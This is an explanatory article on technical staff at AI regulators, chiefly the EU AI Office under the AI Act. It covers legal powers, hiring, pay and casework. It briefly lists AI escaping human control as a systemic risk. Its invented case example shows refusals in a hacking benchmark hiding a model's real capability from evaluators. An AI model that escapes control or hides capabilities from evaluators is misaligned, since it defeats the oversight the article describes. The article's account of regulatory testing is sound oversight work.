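# Technical staff inside AI regulators

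## What an AI regulator is and who its technical staff are

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power over companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence, such as the power to demand documents, order a product changed or withdrawn, or impose a fine. The main example is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. National authorities in the member states also help enforce the Act, and other governments, including New York's, have set up their own offices. These bodies need engineers and scientists as well as lawyers, because legal knowledge alone can't determine whether a company tested its model rigorously enough, or whether a safeguard that worked in the company's demonstration would stop a determined user.

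### Models, providers and systemic risk

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, and it becomes a system once somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface, the example the European Commission gives in its published answers to questions about the Act. *Article 3*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The language models behind chatbots are the obvious example. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

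A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or for free. A company that trains a language model and sells access to it is the model's provider. A second company that builds a medical assistant on top of it is the provider of a system (the Act's term is "downstream provider"), and a hospital that uses the assistant is a deployer. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU. Without that clause the AI Office would have little to supervise, because so many leading developers are American or Chinese.

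Some general-purpose models carry systemic risk, which a European Commission question-and-answer paper describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The legal definition ties the risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The category therefore changes as the technology advances, and somebody has to keep track of what the most advanced models can do. When enforcement began, the European Commission (2026) named several kinds of harm in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*: cyberattacks, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and damage to fundamental rights.

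The Act separates systemic risk from "high risk", which depends on what a system is for, so even a fairly modest program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. A very capable model can pose systemic risk before anyone has built a product on it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, which call for most of the specialist judgement: they must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

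### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply in stages. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) changed some of the dates through an amending law known as the Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibited practices |
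| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against those providers; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement (originally August 2026) |
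| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

For a full year, then, model providers had duties that nobody could enforce. The day after that year ended, the law firm Wilson Sonsini told clients in an alert that the AI Office had spent it supporting implementation, receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them about compliance. The Omnibus did not change the August 2026 date for models. It postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would have had to apply them.

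### Where the AI Office sits

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the European Commission rather than a separate body, and any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) put the Office inside the department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. Its first officials were to come from within the department. Unlike an independent agency, the Office has no board of its own and no power to sign decisions. Under the Decision, its role in an infringement case includes "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission".

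The same Decision also gives the Office the job of speeding up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe, and the organisation chart reflects this. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units: Excellence in AI and Robotics, Regulation and Compliance, AI Safety, AI Innovation and Policy Coordination, AI for Societal Good, and AI in Health and Life Science. The Office also has an adviser on international affairs and a Lead Scientific Adviser, a post that went in 2026 to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems.

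Two of the six units enforce the law. When the Commission presented the Office in 2024, EUbusiness, a news site on EU affairs, wrote that the Regulation and Compliance unit would contribute to investigations and administer sanctions, while the AI Safety unit would concentrate on identifying the systemic risks of very capable models. As enforcement began, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* that the Commission was advertising new contract posts only in two units, one for regulation and compliance and the other for how the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A case against a provider of a frontier model would need both units because, very roughly, the first has the legal expertise and the second understands how the model behaves.

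The AI Office alone enforces the EU's provisions on general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) notes. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale or in use, oversee most AI systems. The Omnibus transferred some of their responsibilities to the AI Office, which now has sole oversight of most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU supervises under its Digital Services Act. The AI Office therefore oversees a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model, while a national authority oversees a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm builds on the same model.

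Parliament and Council evidently saw that this meant more work, because they also wrote a duty to resource the Office into the Act. The operative article requires only "adequate resources". The phrase "permanent personnel with in-depth competences and technical expertise" appears only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so the specific commitment to technical staff is not binding by itself.

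### The ladder of powers

The Commission has four increasingly strong powers over providers of general-purpose models. It may request the documentation that the Act requires them to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91). The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, but it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives (Article 92). For the evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The Commission may also require the provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Finally, it may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual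 turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Article 101).

"Ladder" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a fine is available at every step and some steps don't require the one before. A provider that ignores a request for information, sends misleading answers or refuses access to its model risks a fine for that alone, even if the model turns out to be safe. Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but a provider can be fined for refusing, so the request is effectively an order. The Commission can demand the documentation a provider owes without evaluating the model first, but it can demand that the provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

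For companies with turnover above 500 million euros, the 3% ceiling is higher than the fixed sum. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than 9 billion euros. Christoph also describes a lower ceiling, 1% or 7.5 million euros, for failures to supply information or access. That appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 sets a single ceiling that covers both kinds of failure.

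Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A Commission engineer's conclusion that a provider's tests were too weak may therefore have to hold up against challenges from the provider's engineers and lawyers, and then in court.

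Most matters will probably never reach the stage of formal powers. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and expects to use its formal powers if those discussions do not resolve its concerns. In these dialogues, the provider's specialists explain what they did, and the Office's specialists judge whether the explanation is credible.

### Two conditions for technical staff

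A regulator's technical staff are the employees who judge technical evidence and whose judgements inform decisions that bind companies.

Technical evidence includes the results of model evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do), records of how a company trained a model, descriptions of safeguards, and logs of incidents. Judging this evidence means reaching a conclusion about what it supports, not just collecting it or passing it on. The first condition does not require programming skill. A biologist who has never written software meets it if they can tell whether an exam on handling pathogens measures anything a would-be attacker needs.

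The second condition uses "feeds" rather than "takes" because at the AI Office the staff prepare decisions and the Commission takes them. "Feeds" must still mean more than "influences", or every academic with a widely read paper would qualify, so the regulator's own procedure must provide for the judgement. The decision may concern one company, as a fine does, or a whole class of companies, as when the Commission changes the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It may also be a decision to leave a company alone. A specialist who finds a provider's answers in a compliance dialogue good enough therefore meets the condition, because that judgement helps to settle that no formal demand will follow.

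By this definition, many technically trained people at the AI Office are not technical staff of a regulator. For example, a roboticist in the Excellence in AI and Robotics unit might judge technical evidence to help choose research projects for funding, but this work places no new obligations on any company.

People outside the Office are harder to classify. Regulators are most often confused with AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and study advanced AI but cannot compel companies to act. A tester at one of these, the UK AI Security Institute, may run much the same evaluations as a colleague in Brussels, and Christoph notes that the EU and the United Kingdom both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which works on shared methods. The tester meets the first condition but not the second, because if the tests expose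 a weakness, the developer may well fix it but no decision obliges it to. Even if the tester's report reaches the AI Office and ends up in a case file, the tester remains outside the procedure. The person who meets the definition is the one in Brussels who examined the report and concluded that the Commission could rely on it. The tester may still be a much better evaluator than that person.

A member of the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities, comes closer to being technical staff. An alert from the panel can set off an evaluation, and under Article 92 the Commission may appoint panel members or other independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An expert appointed this way meets both conditions and does the work of technical staff, but isn't an employee, so the expertise leaves when the assignment ends. Whether a contractor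 does the same work depends on the contract. A contractor who runs a fixed set of tests and returns the scores uses little judgment, because an employee has to decide whether the tests drew out everything the model could do. A contractor appointed under Article 92 is in the same position as an appointed panel member.

An engineer who writes industry standards fails the second condition, because the standards are voluntary, the drafting committee belongs to a standards organisation, and nothing the committee adopts is a decision about a particular company. The engineer could still influence the conduct of more companies than any official does. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. An official who determines whether a particular company followed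 the standard or only cited it does meet the second condition.

A lawyer who codes is the easiest case to misclassify, because the skill is so visible. She is still working as a lawyer if she writes a script to sort ten thousand pages of a provider's documents by date and subject. But if she works through the logs of the provider's safety tests, finds that the model stopped early in a third of the runs, and persuades the case team that the reported score is therefore too low, she is doing technical work, whatever her contract calls her. Similarly, the AI Office calls its technical recruits "technology specialists", but one who spends a year drafting speeches and briefing notes is not in a technical role that year, despite the title and training.

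## How the AI Office recruited technical staff

Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission planned to bring 80 people into the new AI Office from outside and transfer 20 from its own departments. Most technical recruits seem to have joined as contract agents, a status that fixes their pay and limits how long they can stay.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024) defines a contract agent as someone who works for the Commission on a fixed-term contract and does not occupy a post listed in its budget. Temporary agents also have fixed-term contracts, but they fill vacant positions or perform highly specialised tasks, and the administrators among them earn considerably more.

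The AI Office's contract agents start with a one-year contract, which can be extended to six years in total. They are officially "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", though they may have to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. The six-year limit also fits badly with the recital in the AI Act that calls for "permanent personnel". The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), a notice for another job, explains that contract agents can sometimes get indefinite contracts, but only in offices, agencies, delegations and representations. Despite its name, the AI Office is part of an ordinary department, and its calls offer only contracts limited to six years. If the EU had created a separate agency, its engineers could probably have stayed longer.

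### The 2024 calls

The Commission opened its first two calls, one for technology specialists and one for administrative assistants, on 7 March 2024, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Applications closed at midday on 27 March. The technology specialists would be contract agents in Function Group IV, the highest of the four bands. The Commission was looking for research scientists, computer scientists, software and data engineers, and hardware specialists.

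The formal requirements were fairly low. Applicants needed a master's degree in a relevant subject and one year of technical work, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Experience of model evaluation or red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) counted in an applicant's favour but was not required. Requiring it would probably have been unrealistic, since very few people had done such work for long in early 2024.

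The Commission expected to hold interviews in late spring and have people at work from autumn 2024, according to its announcement, reprinted in the University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024). But on 12 December, nine months after the calls opened, the Commission still described the calls as "currently undergoing recruitment" in its *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024). Some recruits may well have started by then.

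Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, dates the second round to July 2024 and counts 27 technology specialists from the two rounds together. In May 2024 the Commission had begun looking for experts from national administrations, along with more legal, policy and technology experts (Euronews, 2024). It then offered secondments to six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists, with an application deadline of 25 July (European Commission, 2024). If this was the July round that Transformer counted, some of the 27 were not contract agents but seconded national experts, who work in Brussels while remaining employees of their home administrations. These secondments were for one year and could be extended.

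In December 2024 the Commission began recruiting legal and policy officers, again as contract agents in Function Group IV. Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation, compared with the one year of experience required of engineers. Applications were due by 15 January 2025. The Commission planned to hold interviews in early 2025 and have the first recruits start in spring. The lawyers it hired could expect to join the same case teams as the technology specialists.

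### A temporary post in 2025

For some senior jobs the Commission used temporary contracts instead. In 2025 it advertised for a team leader in the Regulation and Compliance unit, to run work on "Technical Requirements, Conformity Assessment and Regulated Products". The notice required a master's degree in law and at least five years of legal experience, although the title sounds like a job for an engineer. The team leader would supervise technical experts as well as legal and policy officers.

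Running such a team would not by itself make someone technical staff, because a lawyer can approve an engineer's finding without being able to judge the evidence behind it. The Commission recruited for legal expertise, so any recruit's ability to judge that evidence would have been a matter of luck.

The Commission also gave priority to existing EU officials and people who had already passed a competition for permanent posts. It could hire an outsider as a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit for the job. The first contract would run for one to three years, with one possible extension of up to two more, so a temporary agent could leave even sooner than a contract agent. The advertisement gave a grade range of AD5 to AD12 on the administrators' scale, but an outsider could enter at AD8 at most. Basic pay for AD5 to AD8 was €5,973 to €8,652 a month in April 2025, according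 to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) list for temporary agents.

### The 2026 call

The European Commission opened the largest of these calls in July 2026, just before its enforcement powers began. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract agents in 2027, mainly in the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

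Not all 40 openings are for technical staff. The call has four profiles: technology specialist, legal officer, operations specialist and paralegal. The Commission did not divide the openings among them. The technology specialist profile has no minimum degree or number of years of experience, although the usual Function Group IV requirement of a university degree presumably still applies. The Commission listed ten kinds of expertise and invited people to apply if they recognised themselves in one or more.

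The list indicates that the Commission's idea of a technical recruit had broadened. In March 2024 it mostly wanted computer scientists and engineers. By 2026 it also wanted social scientists who could run experiments on AI's effects, people who could protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, auditors, forecasters, and specialists in particular dangers such as chemical weapons or loss of control. A biologist who had never written software could reasonably apply under this call, but would have struggled to qualify under the first.

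### One application from start to finish

Suppose a Latvian engineer has spent four years testing language models for a company in Berlin and wants to join the AI Safety unit. She meets the requirement to be an EU citizen, but a British colleague with the same CV would not. She also needs a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second, so Latvian and good English are enough. For the temporary post in 2025, the Commission set those levels at C1 and B2 on the European scale, roughly "advanced" and "upper intermediate". She must also provide character references and have met any military service obligations.

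Candidates must apply in two places. They fill in the AI Office's own form, listing their skills and experience, before midday on 8 September 2026. They also register with EPSO, the office that runs staff selection for the EU institutions, and apply for at least one profile under its procedure for contract agents, known as CAST. DG CONNECT will select only people who are in the EPSO database, so filling in the AI Office's form alone is not enough.

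Then she waits. A call for expressions of interest is different from an advertisement for a vacancy: the Commission is building up a list of people it might want, and it searches that list every time a position opens. (The text of the call describes the people on the list as interested in "the Platforms directorate", which is a different part of DG CONNECT. The same phrase appears in the summary of the March 2024 call, so somebody probably copied it from an older notice.)

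If a candidate's profile is among the best matches, the Commission may invite her to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. She only had to be registered with EPSO to apply, but she has to pass the test before she can start work. Neither passing the test nor being invited to an interview entitles her to a job. Conflict-of-interest rules also apply, which could matter for somebody coming from an AI company. If she is hired, she signs a one-year contract starting in 2027 at the earliest, and she can stay until 2033 if the Commission keeps extending it.

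### Pay

Pay depends on grade, which depends mainly on an applicant's years of professional experience. The pay amounts below come from *Remuneration* (2025) by Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to the ITER fusion project. The experience bands come from the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) list for contract agents. Both bodies use the EU's common grades for contract staff.

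| Entry grade in Function Group IV | Professional experience | Basic monthly pay from 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Less than 5 years | €4,449.31 |
| 14 | 5 to 17 years | €5,034.18 |
| 16 | 17 years or more | €6,444.59 |

The scale goes up to grade 18, which pays €8,250 a month, but no amount of previous experience lets a recruit start at that grade. The Latvian engineer would start at grade 13, on about €53,400 a year before deductions and allowances. With one more year of experience, she would earn €585 more a month.

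Take-home pay is higher than these figures suggest, because EU staff pay EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and many get allowances. One child adds €527 a month. For the March 2024 call, artificialintelligenceact.eu calculated that someone with two years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner and no children would take home about €4,180 a month. More than five years' experience would raise that to €4,670, and two children under six to €6,170. Someone with no allowances gets less. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, gives a net figure of about €3,856 for grade 13.

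A scale like this works poorly for AI because it suits professions in which people get steadily better over a long career. Somebody who has evaluated language models for four years has done so for about as long as almost anyone, but enters at the bottom grade. An engineer with seventeen years in conventional software enters at grade 16, on nearly €2,000 a month more. The Commission may want both, but if it lacks knowledge of frontier models, the scale pays the wrong one more.

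### Two vacancies at the top

The AI Office opened with two of the most important posts for its technical work unfilled. In June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the Office had no chief scientific adviser or head of the AI Safety unit, and that an announcement was unlikely before the summer. The other unit heads were in place, and several of them had come from inside the Commission, as had the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli.

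The AI Office's AI Safety unit had no permanent head for a year and a half. The Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for MLex, a news service on regulation. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. Before his appointment, the unit had hired some well-regarded specialists, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute.

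The search for a Lead Scientific Adviser took even longer. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that it began inside the Commission. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, that this was a mistake because the EU institutions were very unlikely to already have a highly qualified AI scientist on staff. They also thought a weak appointment would put off good scientists, who would be less willing to work under somebody they did not respect.

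By October 2024 the Commission had found no suitable lead scientific adviser within the EU institutions and decided to let outsiders apply, according to Bertuzzi's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* (2024). Bertuzzi added that "internal political dynamics" had initially delayed the appointment. The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) advertised a temporary agent post at grade AD13, with applications open from 15 November to 13 December. Applicants needed at least 15 years of professional experience, EU citizenship and two EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

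Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* quotes an AI Office official as saying that "dozens" had applied for the post, but in May 2025 the Commission was still choosing. It appointed Alessandro Abate in July 2026, more than two years after the Office opened and about nineteen months after applications closed. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes the role as supporting the scientific assessment of general-purpose models. The Commission already knew of Abate. ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, listed him under Italy among the members of the Scientific Panel.

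Both posts were empty when the Code of Practice came out in 2025. The AI Office also had no scientific adviser for the whole first year of the model providers' duties.

### Why hiring was slow

Several people, most of them speaking to the publication Transformer, have offered explanations for the AI Office's difficulty recruiting technical staff. They cite low pay, slow procedures, the citizenship rule, pressure to balance nationalities, a small pool of European specialists, and the location in Brussels. All of these are plausible, which makes it hard to tell which mattered most.

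The UK AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it was looking for similar people at about the same time. In August 2025 it said it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. That autumn, Transformer put the AI Office at more than 125 staff, including the 27 technology specialists from the 2024 rounds. The technical figures are not quite comparable, because the British one covers technical staff in post, while the European one covers recruits with a particular job title and may leave out technically trained people who arrived by other routes. The institute also had a head start, having launched in 2023. Still, these differences probably don't explain all of the roughly three-to-one gap.

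People usually cite pay first when explaining the AI Office's difficulties in hiring technical staff. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent AI Office job advertisements, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI.

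But the British institute can't match AI companies' pay either, and it still hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. So the gap between public and private pay doesn't explain why one public body hired faster than the other. A more plausible explanation is the difference in their pay rules. The institute has been able to pay more than the normal British civil service rate, whereas András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the EU's rigid scales leave little room to attract people from the private sector. It is hard to judge how much that flexibility mattered without knowing what the institute paid its recruits.

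A temporary agent at AD13, the adviser's grade, earns at least €16,523 a month in basic pay, or nearly €200,000 a year, according to EUR-Lex's *2025 annual update of the remuneration and pensions* (2025). That is more than three times the pay of a new technology specialist, yet the adviser's post took far longer to fill. Dozens of people applied, so pay can't be the whole reason for the nineteen months of deliberation, though the strongest scientists may never have applied because they could earn much more elsewhere, as Petropoulos and Reddel warned.

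The case against the procedure is stronger. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which is a donor to Transformer's publisher, said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited for the AI Office. This is plausible, since by the Commission's dates a specialist who applied in March 2024 could still have been waiting in December. The British government deliberately freed its institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that within three months the institute had recruited people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

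Delescluse's appointment also suggests that procedure contributed to the delay. The Commission took eighteen months to appoint someone with long experience of digital policy. Brussels has plenty of such people, so a shortage of AI scientists does not obviously explain the wait. The Commission may have spent much of that time looking for a scientist before changing its mind. In either case, the delay came partly from how it decided what it wanted.

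The evidence about EPSO, which runs the tests, is weaker. The European Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on organisational mismanagement* (2026) records that in November 2025 Parliament demanded major reforms at EPSO over technical failures and a lack of transparency. But the resolution was about EPSO's competitions, and contract agents take a separate test. It suggests that EU selection has general problems, but not that EPSO delayed the AI Office.

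The written rules differ most clearly on citizenship. The AI Office's calls for contract agents are open only to EU citizens, while the British institute advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. There is an exception to the EU rule, but using it can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief competition economist. Kroet recalled that the Commission answered critics by saying EU rules allow the institutions to employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions. Scott Morton still withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Macron. The Commission said only that it would prefer a European as scientific adviser, but the published requirements included EU citizenship.

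The share of the British institute's 90 technical staff who are not British would indicate how much the citizenship rule limited the AI Office's recruitment, and it would be easy to find out. If the share is small, the institute's openness to foreigners made little difference, but if it is half, the rule could account for a large part of the gap.

The claim about national balance is less well supported. Transformer reported that pressure to balance all 27 nationalities slowed hiring further. Baneth doubted that any firm rule existed and thought an unspoken political wish more likely. In a July 2026 notice, the European Commission (2026) named 14 member states whose citizens are under-represented on its staff, including Germany, Poland and Latvia, but also stated that it recruits strictly on merit and reserves no jobs for any nationality. It had encouraged applicants from a similar list in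 the 2025 notice for a team leader. Such encouragement would not slow hiring by itself, but informal pressure could, particularly for a prominent post such as the adviser's. Nobody has identified a candidate who lost out because of it. The British institute is not a useful comparison here because it does not have to balance 27 nationalities.

Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, gave a different reason: "the pool of European nationality AI talent is very small". The pool can't be small for lack of people, because the EU has a far larger population than the United Kingdom. The UK institute could recruit specialists from most of the world, so a small European pool is a handicap mainly because of the citizenship rule. Pal also said that many of the best Europeans have left for better-paid jobs in the United States, or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

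The only evidence on the effect of location is a few individual moves. At least two members of the AI Office left for the British institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. Grosse-Holz moved from the institute to the AI Office, and Brauner came from Oxford, so the AI Office can attract people from the United Kingdom. The two who left may have wanted to live in the United Kingdom, but they may equally have wanted higher pay, less paperwork or different work.

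The difference in the kind of work gets less attention than it should. The institute has no rules to enforce and, as Uuk pointed out, many of its staff may concentrate entirely on advanced models. The AI Office has to hire people who will fit into a legal procedure and consider conflicts of interest, since someone hired from an AI company might later investigate a former employer. Some of its caution may come from having legal powers. Funding matters too, as the institute began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer quoted.

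In spring 2025 the Commission planned to expand the AI Office from 100 to 140 full-time positions by the end of that year. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply for Agence Europe in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Virkkunen's figures indicate that the office does have technical staff, but they don't explain why the first call ran past its planned start date or why the two most important technical posts stayed empty for so long.

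The British comparison shows that a government can hire dozens of AI specialists within about two years without matching AI companies' pay. It fits best with the complaints about slow procedures, the citizenship rule and rigid pay scales. It doesn't show how much each one matters, because the British institute differed on all three and also had more money, an earlier start, a different city and no enforcement duties. The 2027 recruitment may provide more evidence, since the Commission has kept the pay scale, the citizenship rule and the location but broadened the range of specialists it will consider. If it fills the technical jobs quickly this time, the old rules were less of an obstacle than its critics thought, and the way it ran the first rounds was probably more of one.

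## What the work consists of from day to day

Technology specialists at the AI Office test models, read what companies write about their models, question the companies about it, and explain their conclusions to lawyers. In its July 2026 call, the European Commission listed four groups of tasks. Specialists develop methods and benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure what general-purpose models can do and what systemic risks they pose, and they run the evaluations. They look for possible infringements of the AI Act and investigate them, sometimes jointly with member states. They watch the technology and the market for new risks. They also deal with companies, governments and scientists, and help write the Office's procedures.

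According to a 2025 European Commission notice for an administrative job in the AI Safety unit, the unit develops testing protocols, leads the design of model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its limits), checks whether companies follow the Code of Practice, and responds to alerts from the Scientific Panel. It also prepares the Commission's decisions to request documents and information. An engineer from an AI company would find the testing familiar, but has probably never drafted a demand that another company's lawyers will search for flaws.

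### Ten kinds of specialist

The Commission divided the technology specialists in the 2026 call into ten sub-profiles. The questions in the right-hand column are invented examples of what each kind of specialist might contribute.

| Sub-profile | Main expertise | A question for this person |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Training language models, AI agents, computer vision | Could a late change in training explain this behaviour? |
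| AI software engineering | Building and running complex AI systems | Can the Office rerun the provider's test itself? |
| Sociotechnical | Experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society | Does the manipulation study resemble real use of the chatbot? |
| Security | Protecting model weights, security audits, AI-enabled cyber threats | Could an employee copy the weights unnoticed? |
| Safety | Model evaluations, red teaming, safeguards, monitoring | Did the testers try hard enough to get round the safeguards? |
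| Technical project management | Coordinating complex AI projects | Which results does the team need before the meeting? |
| Audit and compliance | Checking models and systems against legal requirements | Did the company do what its own safety policy promised? |
| Risk areas | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation | Does the model help with the step that attackers find hard? |
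| Infrastructure | Chips, data centres, the hardware supply chain | Is the stated training compute plausible for this hardware? |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, scenarios, the economics of AI | How soon will much cheaper models be able to do this? |

The categories overlap considerably. A penetration tester, for example, could apply under security, safety or risk. The Commission also invited people with other combinations of skills, so the list is better read as a description of the skills it wants to add than as a set of separate jobs.

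If half of the roughly 40 openings went to technology specialists, the Office would gain about two people for each specialty on the list. Expertise among its current staff is already uneven. In the parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported, Virkkunen singled out only one technical background, cybersecurity. In some of the other fields, the Office may depend on one or two people.

Contractors will do part of the testing. In *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, a talk to researchers in July 2025, Sioli listed a tender to build capacity for evaluation and enforcement, and a network of evaluators. Staff at the Office still have to specify what the contractors should test and decide whether to believe the results.

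### The case team

A case team is a group of technical, legal and operations staff who together examine whether a company has broken the AI Act. A unit, by contrast, is a permanent part of the organisation. In the more common arrangement, lawyers run a case and occasionally send an engineer a question. The engineer usually arrives after the lawyers have decided what to ask for, so she can improve the wording but may be too late to suggest asking for something else.

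According to the 2026 call, the legal officers on these teams investigate possible infringements and contribute to guidelines, standards and further legislation. The Commission wanted people who had carried out audits or investigations, either at an authority or while advising regulated companies, so some of the lawyers may know from experience how a company prepares its answers.

Operations specialists keep track of what the Office knows about each provider. They sort incoming messages, chase replies, brief colleagues before meetings, and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. Paralegals organise the case file and take a first look at the evidence. A regulator needs records it can search to notice when a company's account differs from what it said six months earlier.

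### What a team does with one sentence

In an invented example, a provider sends the AI Office a 200-page report on a new model. On page 94, the provider writes, "The model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks," and cites a test in which the model solved 11 of 60 hacking exercises.

The engineer, a security specialist, first examines the word "help". It could mean enabling a beginner to break into systems or making a professional team faster, and the company doesn't say which. It also doesn't say what it compared the model with. She then finds in the test logs that the company counted 49 failures, but in 22 of them the model had refused to attempt the exercise, as the company had trained it to do.

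That is a reasonable way to count when measuring what an ordinary customer can do with the product. But a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the skill, and a determined attacker may find a way round it. Without the refusals, the model would have solved between 11 and 33 exercises, a success rate of 18% to 55%. The engineer writes half a page explaining that the test doesn't support the sentence, and that running the same exercises on a version of the model that doesn't refuse would largely settle the matter. She doesn't call the sentence false, because she doesn't know whether it is.

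The lawyer wants to know which legal duty is at stake. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it properly, so a poor test could be an infringement even if the model turns out to be harmless. He looks up the company's own safety policy and finds a promise to test dangerous skills with the safeguards switched off. The promise helps a lot, because it is easier to prove that a company skipped a promised test than to prove what the model can do.

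He also objects to the engineer's draft question, which asks the company to "explain its approach to refusals", because the company could answer with two pages of generalities. They rewrite it to ask for the result of every exercise, the exact version of the model, and whether each failure was a refusal. The lawyer then advises whether to raise this in an informal dialogue or recommend a formal request, where a misleading answer could itself lead to a fine.

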